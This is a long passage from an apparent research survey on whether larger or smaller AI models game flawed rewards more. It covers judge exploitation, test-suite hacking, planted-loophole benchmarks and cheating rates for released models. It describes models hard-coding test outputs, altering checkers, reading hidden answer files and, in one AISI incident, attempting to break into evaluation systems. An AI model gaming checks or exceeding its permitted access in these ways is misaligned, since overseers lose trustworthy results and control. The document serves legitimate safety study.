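When the judge is the limiting factor, a larger policy may begin to exploit the judge's errors sooner. Raychev and colleagues saw signs of this with a 4B reasoning judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their highest ratings near the end of training, around step 460. The 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130, although the 8B policy's peak was the highest of the four. In a run with a 4B policy, the rating from its own judge rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while the reference rating fell by 301. With verdict-only judges, by contrast, larger policies did better across the range of sizes.

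Strong policies can also exploit weak judges on tasks with definite answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained on mathematics problems learned to exploit a frozen, weaker judge, and that it learned to do so faster when they weakened the judge further.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) make a comparison that extends to larger policies. They trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a rubric listed the points that a good answer should contain, and a judge decided which of them the answer contained. A panel of three frontier models, which was not used in training, checked the judge's decisions. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria, and the strong judge,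 GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

The researchers measured exploitation by looking at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $w$ is the weight of a criterion, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With the weak judge and a 7B policy, the rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. In a typical error, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

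When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run with 14B and 32B policies, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The 32B policy, more than four times the size of the original, thus exploited the judge to a similar degree. The rate doesn't show how many points each policy gained in total, so a larger policy could have collected more undeserved credit, or more deserved credit. The researchers trained each policy only once, so smaller differences between sizes remain possible.

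A strong judge did not prevent gaming when the rubric was incomplete. After the 7B policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, a panel using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The trained policy wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

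Limited capacity can therefore matter in both the policy and the judge. A small policy may favour length because it can learn little else from the comparisons, and a weak judge may reward length or superficial coverage whatever the policy's size. A larger policy does not correct the judge's errors, and with some judges it may start exploiting those errors earlier in training.

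## Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward

A reward can be flawed even when no model judges the output. A test suite may accept broken programs, or a formula may measure the speed of traffic when the designer cares about how long journeys take. A larger policy may exploit such a reward more or less often than a smaller one, depending on how size affects its chances, before training starts, of solving the task and of exploiting the reward.

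### Two starting probabilities

Suppose that a policy solves a task with probability $s$, exploits the reward with probability $h$, and otherwise fails. Solutions and exploits both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn nothing. Training has the same objective as in preference training, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

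Solutions and exploits receive the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities relative to failures by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline. If the initial policy solves the task with probability $s$ = 1% and exploits the reward with probability $h$ = 0.5%, and the factor is 100, the trained policy solves the task 40% of the time, exploits the reward 20% of the time and fails 40% of the time. As the penalty weakens, failures disappear and the share of exploits approaches $h/(s+h)$. The table gives three invented cases.

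| Starting policy | Solves the task, $s$ | Exploits the reward, $h$ | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor at the task, sometimes finds the exploit | 1% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Better at both | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| Never finds the exploit | any level above 0 | 0 | 0% |

The second policy starts out exploiting the reward four times as often as the first, but it solves the task 30 times as often, so it ends up exploiting the reward far less. Gaming falls with size if $s$ grows by a larger factor than $h$, and rises if $h$ grows by a larger factor. It could also rise and then fall. If a small model never finds the exploit, a medium one resembles the first row, and a large one resembles the second, gaming goes from 0% to 33% and then to 6%.

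A language model gives almost any answer a tiny probability, so $h$ is rarely exactly zero. But training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. If the exploit has a probability of one in a million and a training run samples 60,000 answers, the chance that the exploit appears at all is only about 6%.

### When the ratio changes

Ordinary training takes gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps do not keep the ratio fixed. For a softmax policy, if the solution and the exploit are single answers to a single prompt, the ratio changes at the rate

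$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{s}{h}=(s-h)(1-s-h),$$

so whichever starts out more likely gains on the other. The effect can be large. Take a prompt with only three possible answers: a solution, an exploit and a failure. If $s$ starts at 1% and $h$ at 0.5%, exploits make up only about 3% of rewarded answers by the time the policy earns the reward 95% of the time. If the starting values are the other way round, they make up about 97%. A small difference between two models at the start can therefore become a very large one.

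If the exploit earns $\delta$ more than an honest solution, the ratio $h/s$ is also multiplied by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. In the second row of the table, with $\beta=0.1$, an exploit that earns 1.2 instead of 1 would make up 33% of rewarded answers instead of 6%.

An exploit learned on one prompt can also spread to others, because all prompts use the same network. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer (101,706 parameters) and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for all 64.

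Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem. When the same wrong answer earned reward on every problem, the share was 16% after training, an increase within the variation between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points with the universal wrong answer but still fell with the single-problem ones.

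Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on other problems, and rejecting it makes the network less likely to. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems on which the same answer was accepted no longer mattered. Tampering with a checker usually works on every task, so it should spread more easily than a mistake that happens to pass one incomplete test.

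These experiments used a single network size, and the researchers planted the wrong answers through earlier supervised training, so the results don't show whether exploits spread more easily in larger models. The theory gives one reason to expect less spread in more capable models. To a first approximation, training on other prompts makes a wrong answer more likely if the share of its probability that falls on prompts that accept it is higher than the policy's overall pass rate. A capable model starts with a higher pass rate, so fewer exploits would meet this condition, although an exploit that works on every prompt would meet it until the pass rate reaches 100%. Li and colleagues note that the influences this approximation leaves out are about as large as those it includes.

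### Larger agents with a different strategy

The best-known evidence that larger models game rewards more comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues. They trained agents in four simulated environments on nine flawed rewards, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. The agents learned from scratch, so differences in pretraining could not affect the comparison.

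| Environment | What the designer wants | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell with size | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | A balance of health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | A high score, in one case with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost to the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

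In one traffic task, cars from a side road have to merge onto a highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small policies let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger policies stop their cars on the side road, so the highway traffic never has to slow down.

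In a hypothetical example where the reward is average speed, 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 28 metres per second and the average is 26.6, but the people in the waiting car never arrive. Staying put gets a higher reward than merging, so training favours it in a policy that can do both.

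The switch happened at a particular network size, where the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped. It would have been hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. The softmax example suggests one way a gradual change in starting probabilities could produce a sudden switch, but Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Some of their cases are less clear examples of gaming than others. In the COVID simulation, the proxy didn't account for political unpopularity. The larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which would have been unpopular but kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. In the insulin task, larger policies reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. In both cases, the larger policy did better on everything the proxy measured but worse on something it left out. The smaller policy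 had a higher true reward largely because it was worse at pursuing the proxy.

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that kept the plane from moving, but larger networks did not lower the true reward overall.

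For the other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, a larger network did not lower the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic environment, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. These results suggest that network size matters mainly because it affects what an agent can do, and that other changes can have the same effect.

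Pan and colleagues also checked whether the rewards were bad measures of what the designer wanted. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a clear positive correlation even after training, although it was weaker than at the start. Only the traffic proxy that replaced journey time with speed had a negative correlation. A positive correlation is therefore not enough to prevent gaming. Because the researchers chose the nine rewards to produce mismatches, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often larger agents game their rewards in general.

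### A size threshold in coding models

Language models begin reinforcement learning with knowledge from pretraining, and a small model may not know enough to find an exploit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems using an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. The models saw the problems but not the tests or their weaknesses. A program counted as gaming the tests if it earned at least 80% of the marks on the flawed suite but less than 10% on a complete one.

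The study used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and gives these final rates for three of them:

| Model | Programs that gamed the tests | Recognised the exploit when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8% | 10% |
| 7B | 48% | 62% |
| 14B | 65% | 78% |

For the last column, Beigi and colleagues showed each trained model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. For each program, they asked the model whether it was correct, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. The column gives the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions clearly and specifically.

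These figures fit the idea that the 1.5B model rarely gamed the tests because it rarely found a way to. They don't prove it, since a model that never discovered an exploit during training would also have had little chance to learn to describe one. The timing in the 14B model is better evidence, because that model could explain exploits by about step 103 but did not regularly exploit the tests until about step 164. Removing the internal directions linked to the three kinds of answer also lowered its gaming rate by 26 percentage points, with little effect on ordinary coding ability.

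The comparison between the 7B and 14B models may not be entirely fair, because the 7B model's recognition score matches the study's result for a base model, while the 14B figures match its main run with an instruction-tuned model. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, instruction tuning raised recognition scores in all three model families tested. It may therefore explain part of the rise from 7B to 14B, but it is less likely to explain a jump from 8% to 48%.

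Another experiment shows that a model with a low rate of gaming can still be capable of it. When Beigi and colleagues switched the 14B model to the complete test suite partway through training, gaming fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still describe the exploits about as well as before. After they restored the flawed tests, gaming returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

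### A reward that small models exploit more

A month later, a study of models that read images found the opposite trend. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. Their simplest reward checks only whether the model refused:

| | Refuses | Answers |
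|---|---|---|
| Dangerous question | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless question | −1.5 | +1.5 |

If a model thinks that a question is dangerous with probability $p$, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is more than one third. In the main training set, 36% of the questions were dangerous. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would therefore do best by refusing everything, for an average reward of 0.12 per question, compared with −0.12 for answering everything. A model that could always tell them apart would earn 2.04. The exploit is attractive only to a model that is bad at the task.

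A much larger model judged the answers. It classified an answer as gaming if, for example, the trained model refused without good reason or gave a generic reply that ignored the picture. It also scored each answer against the one the same trained model gave before reinforcement learning. The second reward in the table gives extra credit for using words from a reference answer.

| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
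|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming, simplest reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Gaming, reward with reference answers | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Worse than before, reward with reference answers | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

Larger models gamed both rewards less. Some of this decrease may come from how gaming was measured, because a small model's ordinary mistakes can look like the generic or irrelevant replies that count as gaming. But a decrease is also what one would expect from the reward calculation if larger models are better at recognising dangerous questions.

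Even so, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers under the simplest reward were worse than before training. That reward does not measure the content of an answer, and it subtracts 0.01 points for each word. A helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore loses 1 of its 1.5 points, while a useless short answer loses almost none. This probably explains part of the decline in quality. The 32B model was good enough at the task to avoid unnecessary refusals, but it still had an incentive to give short, empty answers.

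Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, at most 1 point for a similar reply and −1 for anything else. A helpful answer can never score as high as the refusal phrase under this reward, so skill at the task offers no protection. The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. With two of the three, size made little difference, and gaming stayed at 48% to 53% with one and 67% to 68% with the other. With the third, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

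The results differ from those of the coding study because of what the small models could already do. Refusing a request is easy for a chat model of any size, so $h$ was probably high from the start, and the larger models differed in being better at the task. In the coding study, the exploit required knowledge that the smallest model seems to have lacked. Both results fit the two-probability model, but this explanation remains an interpretation because neither study measured $s$ and $h$ at every size before training.

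### Making the exploit easier or harder

A more direct test changes the difficulty of an exploit while keeping the model the same. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a model games a reward when the loophole is easier than the task. They trained a 7B model on mathematics problems with the answer leaked in the prompt. In some runs the prompt stated the answer directly, and in others the model had to work it out in one to three steps, for instance by calculating 3 × 3 + 3 instead of reading 12.

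Making the loophole harder delayed gaming but didn't prevent it, since the model took longer to earn high rewards but still ended close to the maximum in every case. Even the three-step loophole was probably easier than most of the problems, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when solving the problem is easier than exploiting the loophole.

The same premise underlies TRACE, a method for detecting gaming. Wang and colleagues cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and force it to answer. A model that is using a loophole can often earn the reward after only a small part of its reasoning, while one that is solving the problem needs most of it. They also found that a second model that only read the reasoning was worse at detecting gaming by stronger models, whose explanations looked more convincing. Studies that detect gaming by reading the reasoning may therefore underestimate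 it in larger models.

### A few bad examples

Training data can also make an exploit easier to find. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the code that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by altering the problem or the checker. The researchers could always compute the correct result, so they could identify cheating without a judge.

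Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to game the reward through reinforcement learning alone, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The other six improved at the puzzle instead, and model size had no clear effect on which models gamed the reward.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The stronger model had cheated in 1.2% of the examples, apparently mostly when it could not find a solution. The results now differed more by size. By the end, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gamed the reward in more than 96% of their answers, while models with 3 and 4 billion stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly gamed it, so size alone did not explain the difference.

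Khalifa and colleagues also updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the 7B and 8B models. This difference in training method could explain part of the difference between the groups.

The smaller models also had enough capacity to learn the exploit, but they needed more examples of it. In a further experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, the researchers raised the share of cheating examples to 5%, 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually gamed the reward about 80% of the time at every level. Qwen2.5-3B did so about 19% of the time at the 5% level and about half the time at the higher levels.

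Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning on data with 5% cheating was associated with less gaming. A plausible reason is that the other 95% of the examples taught the model to solve the puzzle, raising $s$ as well as $h$.

The results for the 7B Qwen model are harder to reconcile with a fixed ratio. Without the cheating examples, the model hardly ever gamed the reward and learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. With 1.2% cheating examples, its chance of exploiting the reward rose from near zero to above 96%. If it could already solve a fair share of the puzzles at the start, a fixed ratio would have kept gaming rare. Altering the checker works on every puzzle, so a likely explanation is that the exploit spread across prompts. Li and colleagues suggest the same explanation for this study but have not tested it.

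### How soon gaming takes over

Models of different sizes may take different amounts of time to learn an exploit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this with 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. It defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward.

A model that gamed the reward more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The two-probability model would allow for this because a high $h$ matters less when $s$ is also high. But the same starting model could also have very different onset times depending on how the researchers trained it.

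Sampling more answers to each prompt could make gaming start earlier. If $h$ is 0.5%, the chance that a batch contains an exploit is about 8% with 16 answers and 27% with 64. Putting easy problems first also tended to make gaming start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the difficult problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with exploits.

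Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of correct answers, exploits and other answers on each problem. It learns from real training runs how a rewarded answer to one problem changes these probabilities on the rest. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6B model, then gave it the 4B model's starting probabilities and used it to predict the onset under eight training set-ups. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the 4B model were off by 23.5%, because onset times varied so much between runs.

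This suggests that gaming spread similarly at both sizes once the simulator accounted for the different starting points. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of size on $s$ and $h$ from its effect on training itself. The evidence covers only two sizes from one model family, and the main test used a single kind of exploit.

That exploit may also have been unusually easy to find. The prompt mentioned the part of the checking process that a model could exploit, whereas the models in the study by Beigi and colleagues had no such clue. This could explain why a 0.6B model supplied useful data on gaming when a 1.5B model in their study rarely gamed its tests.

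Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real runs of the same model, gaming took over nearly twice as late with these orders as with four ordinary ones. A difference in when models of different sizes start gaming may therefore have nothing to do with size, unless the models train on the same problems in the same order, with the same number of samples per problem.

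## Coding agents of different strength

A coding agent is a language model that writes files, runs programs and revises its work over many steps. It can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so developers often judge the code by whether it passes tests. The tests act as a flawed reward even without training, because the agent reads the results and keeps revising until they improve.

Several benchmarks measure how often released agents game such tests. Weaker agents look worse in some and stronger agents in others, partly because the benchmarks count a weak agent's failures differently.

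### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for software that reads a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests combine these features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and every reference solution passes both sets of tests.

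The measure of gaming is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied much more. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. Strong models had gaps too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points when running Opus 4.6.

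The gap also grew with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs were difficult and some long ones fairly easy.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to game the tests more. However, if every model passes nearly all the visible tests, $s_{\text{visible}}$ is close to 1 and the gap is roughly $1-s_{\text{hidden}}$, the share of hidden tests that the program fails. Ranking models by this gap is almost the same as ranking them by programming skill. Programs from the study show how little the gap reveals about its cause:

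| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed against other tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Genuine but incomplete C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Program that does not work at all | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first program is clearly an exploit. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Earlier in the same run, it had written the real compiler in the fourth row, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it did better on the visible tests.

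Claude's C Compiler is the clearest sign that the gap can have causes other than gaming the visible tests, because nobody had optimised it for SpecBench. The compiler, which Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, failed hidden tests mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the tests used in its development, which contained only valid programs.

The last row shows another floor effect, in which a model too weak to pass any visible test looks as honest as one that solves the whole task.

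### Failure, narrow solutions and exploits

A low hidden score can mean that the agent failed at the task, that it wrote a solution that fits only the visible tests, or that it deliberately exploited them. Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs with isolated features, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs with isolated features.

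The database in the table is a typical narrow solution. Its code for grouping rows could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added, because the two parts shared no record of the columns. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests in this case.

SpecBench therefore mainly documents narrow solutions, which are shortcuts even when they aren't deliberate. The trend also fits the argument that a model falls back on a simple rule when it can't manage the intended one, but it is not evidence that weaker models look for loopholes more often.

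One experiment helps distinguish lack of ability from lack of incentive. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could connect the features once the tests rewarded it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. The researchers infer that agents found the combinations in these other tasks hard to build. Running the experiment separately on weak and strong models would show how much of the trend comes from ability.

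### How far the task is beyond the model

A more direct approach is to plant an exploit and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text games, where each agent also has access to a set of files. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one file contains the secret word, and a bug in the game's source code fills in the missing letters of a short guess. Software flags any agent that opens the file or uses the bug.

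This avoids relying on a judge, but it still counts some accidental uses of a bug. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the bug lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable model could trigger a bug by mistake.

The researchers first made the games harder for five models. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and scrambled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. In most games and for most models, gaming the system became more common as difficulty increased. Each rate comes from only ten games, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

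They then made the Wordle solution progressively harder to find. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Gaming fell as the exploit became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the solution every time at the easiest level and never at the others. Part of that drop may not be due to difficulty, because a model could take the location in the prompt as permission to open the file.

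These results suggest that a model's size matters mainly in relation to the task and the exploit. Suppose that a task requires ability $T$, an exploit requires ability $E$, and a model with ability $a$ solves the task honestly whenever it can. The model games the task only if

$$E\le a<T.$$

This is an all-or-nothing version of the two-probability model of reinforcement learning. The table shows three invented cases.

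| Model's ability | Task needs 7, exploit needs 3 | Task needs 10, exploit needs 3 | Task needs 7, exploit needs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Games the task | Games the task | Fails |
| 8 | Solves the task | Games the task | Solves the task |

Making the task harder, as in the second case, puts the strongest model in the position the middle one was in before. So even if a larger model games a fixed set of tasks less often, it may not game tasks less often in practice, because people tend to give stronger models harder work.

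Real models don't follow this rule exactly, since some use an exploit on tasks they could solve and others don't use one on tasks they can't. Among the 12 models that Roth and colleagues ranked, the correlation between the rate of winning without gaming and the rate of gaming was only about 0.33, calculated from the published averages. It drops to about 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which won least often.

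The evidence also comes from games, where opening a stray file may seem more acceptable than it would at work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since planted exploits the same way in a benchmark of real command-line and coding tasks.

### A score that skill cannot reach

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three tasks in which only a shortcut can produce the highest score. Agents write programs to predict a value from a table of data. In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as a single user, and the value to predict is

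$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}.$$

An honest program can learn how the features $x$ affect the value. The offset $b_e$ depends only on the source $e$, not on the features, so the program can recover it only by averaging earlier values from that source. This improves the public score because the public test contains the same sources, but it gives no advantage on the hidden test, where all the sources are new.

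The second task's training data contains near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are random, with even odds, so the expected accuracy of a program that doesn't cheat is at most 50%.

Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate partly reflects inactivity, since 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among Kimi's runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

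Gaming fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 47.9% of runs with 100,000 rows. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, which fits the results from harder and easier games. But the trend did not hold for the task with shared sources, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score.

The overall rate includes narrow solutions as well as deliberate exploits. The two language models that judged the runs were told to count a solution as gaming even if it came to depend on the flaw through ordinary optimisation. Averaging by source is also a normal technique when future data will come from the same sources. Half of the runs included a rule against exploiting shared sources and similar flaws. The rule made the intended task clearer but lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

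Most agents recognised the shortcut. For six of the seven, another judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the gamed runs it examined. Agents that recognised the shortcut didn't always consider it wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its gamed runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its own.

### Tests with no honest solution

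*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that stronger coding models cheat more. The researchers altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. In one problem, the specification implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

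The strongest model tested, GPT-5, cheated most on tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects. It passed 76% of the tasks in which one test contradicted the specification and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally cheated more often.

The same data include exceptions to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, although they were newer and more capable. On short programming problems with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

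The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time and OpenAI's o3 more than 85% of the time under the loosest instructions. Under the strictest, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% but o3's fell only to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving agents a way to ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it lowered Opus 4.1's rate much less.

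ImpossibleBench also counts only successful cheating. To cheat without editing the test files, an agent has to write code that passes the altered test and all the others, which takes skill. A weak agent that tries this and fails counts as honest. SpecBench has the opposite bias, because it counts a weak agent as gaming if it tries to do the work properly but fails the hidden tests. The two benchmarks could therefore show opposite trends even if weak and strong models were equally inclined to cheat.

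### Rates for released models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids part of this problem by counting attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers tests in which a model must find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules allow hacking only within a set scope. A language model reviewed each run for out-of-scope or forbidden actions, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test.

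Every model attempted to cheat in some runs, but AISI found no clear trend with capability. It concluded that training methods, including training for good behaviour, have a large influence on cheating. The measured rates are lower bounds because the reviewing model can miss attempts, perhaps more often with stronger models.

One incident fits the idea that models game tasks more when they can't solve them. AISI had accidentally made a test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

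In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further figures from the same tests.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
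| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the newest models cheated least, which seems to contradict the trend in ImpossibleBench. The small differences among the models that cheated least mean little, because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but it doesn't measure the effect of model size.

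Developers of closed models generally don't disclose parameter counts, so outsiders can't plot these rates against size. The models also differ in training. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%, and later training may lower it again. A company with more resources may be able to both build a larger model and train it more against cheating, which would make it look as if size reduced cheating.

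A model that recognises a planted loophole as a test may leave it alone, and stronger models may be better at recognising such tests. They would then exploit loopholes less often in tests than in ordinary use. A model that believes it is in an artificial exercise may instead treat the loophole as part of the puzzle, and so exploit it more often than in ordinary use.

The definition of cheating also varies. Gray Swan's examples of cheating include an agent that had to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. This could just as easily be carelessness as gaming, and a more capable agent might avoid it by checking first.

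### Models from the same family

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences, because the same developer made them, probably with similar methods. The table gives three such pairs, each listing first the model that its developer sells as larger or more capable.

| Pair | Source | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | Roth and colleagues | 8.5% | 10.0% |
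| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Prasad and colleagues | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Prasad and colleagues | 62.2% | 65.3% |

The differences are small and aren't all in the same direction. For the Claude and Gemini pairs, the 95% intervals overlap substantially. Both models in each of those pairs ran in the same agent software, so the software can't explain the results. However, the two Gemini models come from slightly different versions.

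The GPT-5.4 averages combine different kinds of exploit. The mini model used bugs in 40% of runs and the full model in 28%, a difference of three runs out of 25. The mini model never read or altered its opponent's instructions in two-player games, while the full model did each in 2.9% of runs. In games with a hidden solution file, the mini model won honestly far less often than the full model (34% against 60%), but it was no more likely to look up the answer, as neither model opened the file.

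Differences within a model family can be larger. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out six days apart, and their rates in Gray Swan's tests were 8.0% and 18.6%. Without parameter counts and training details, it is unclear whether size contributed to the difference.

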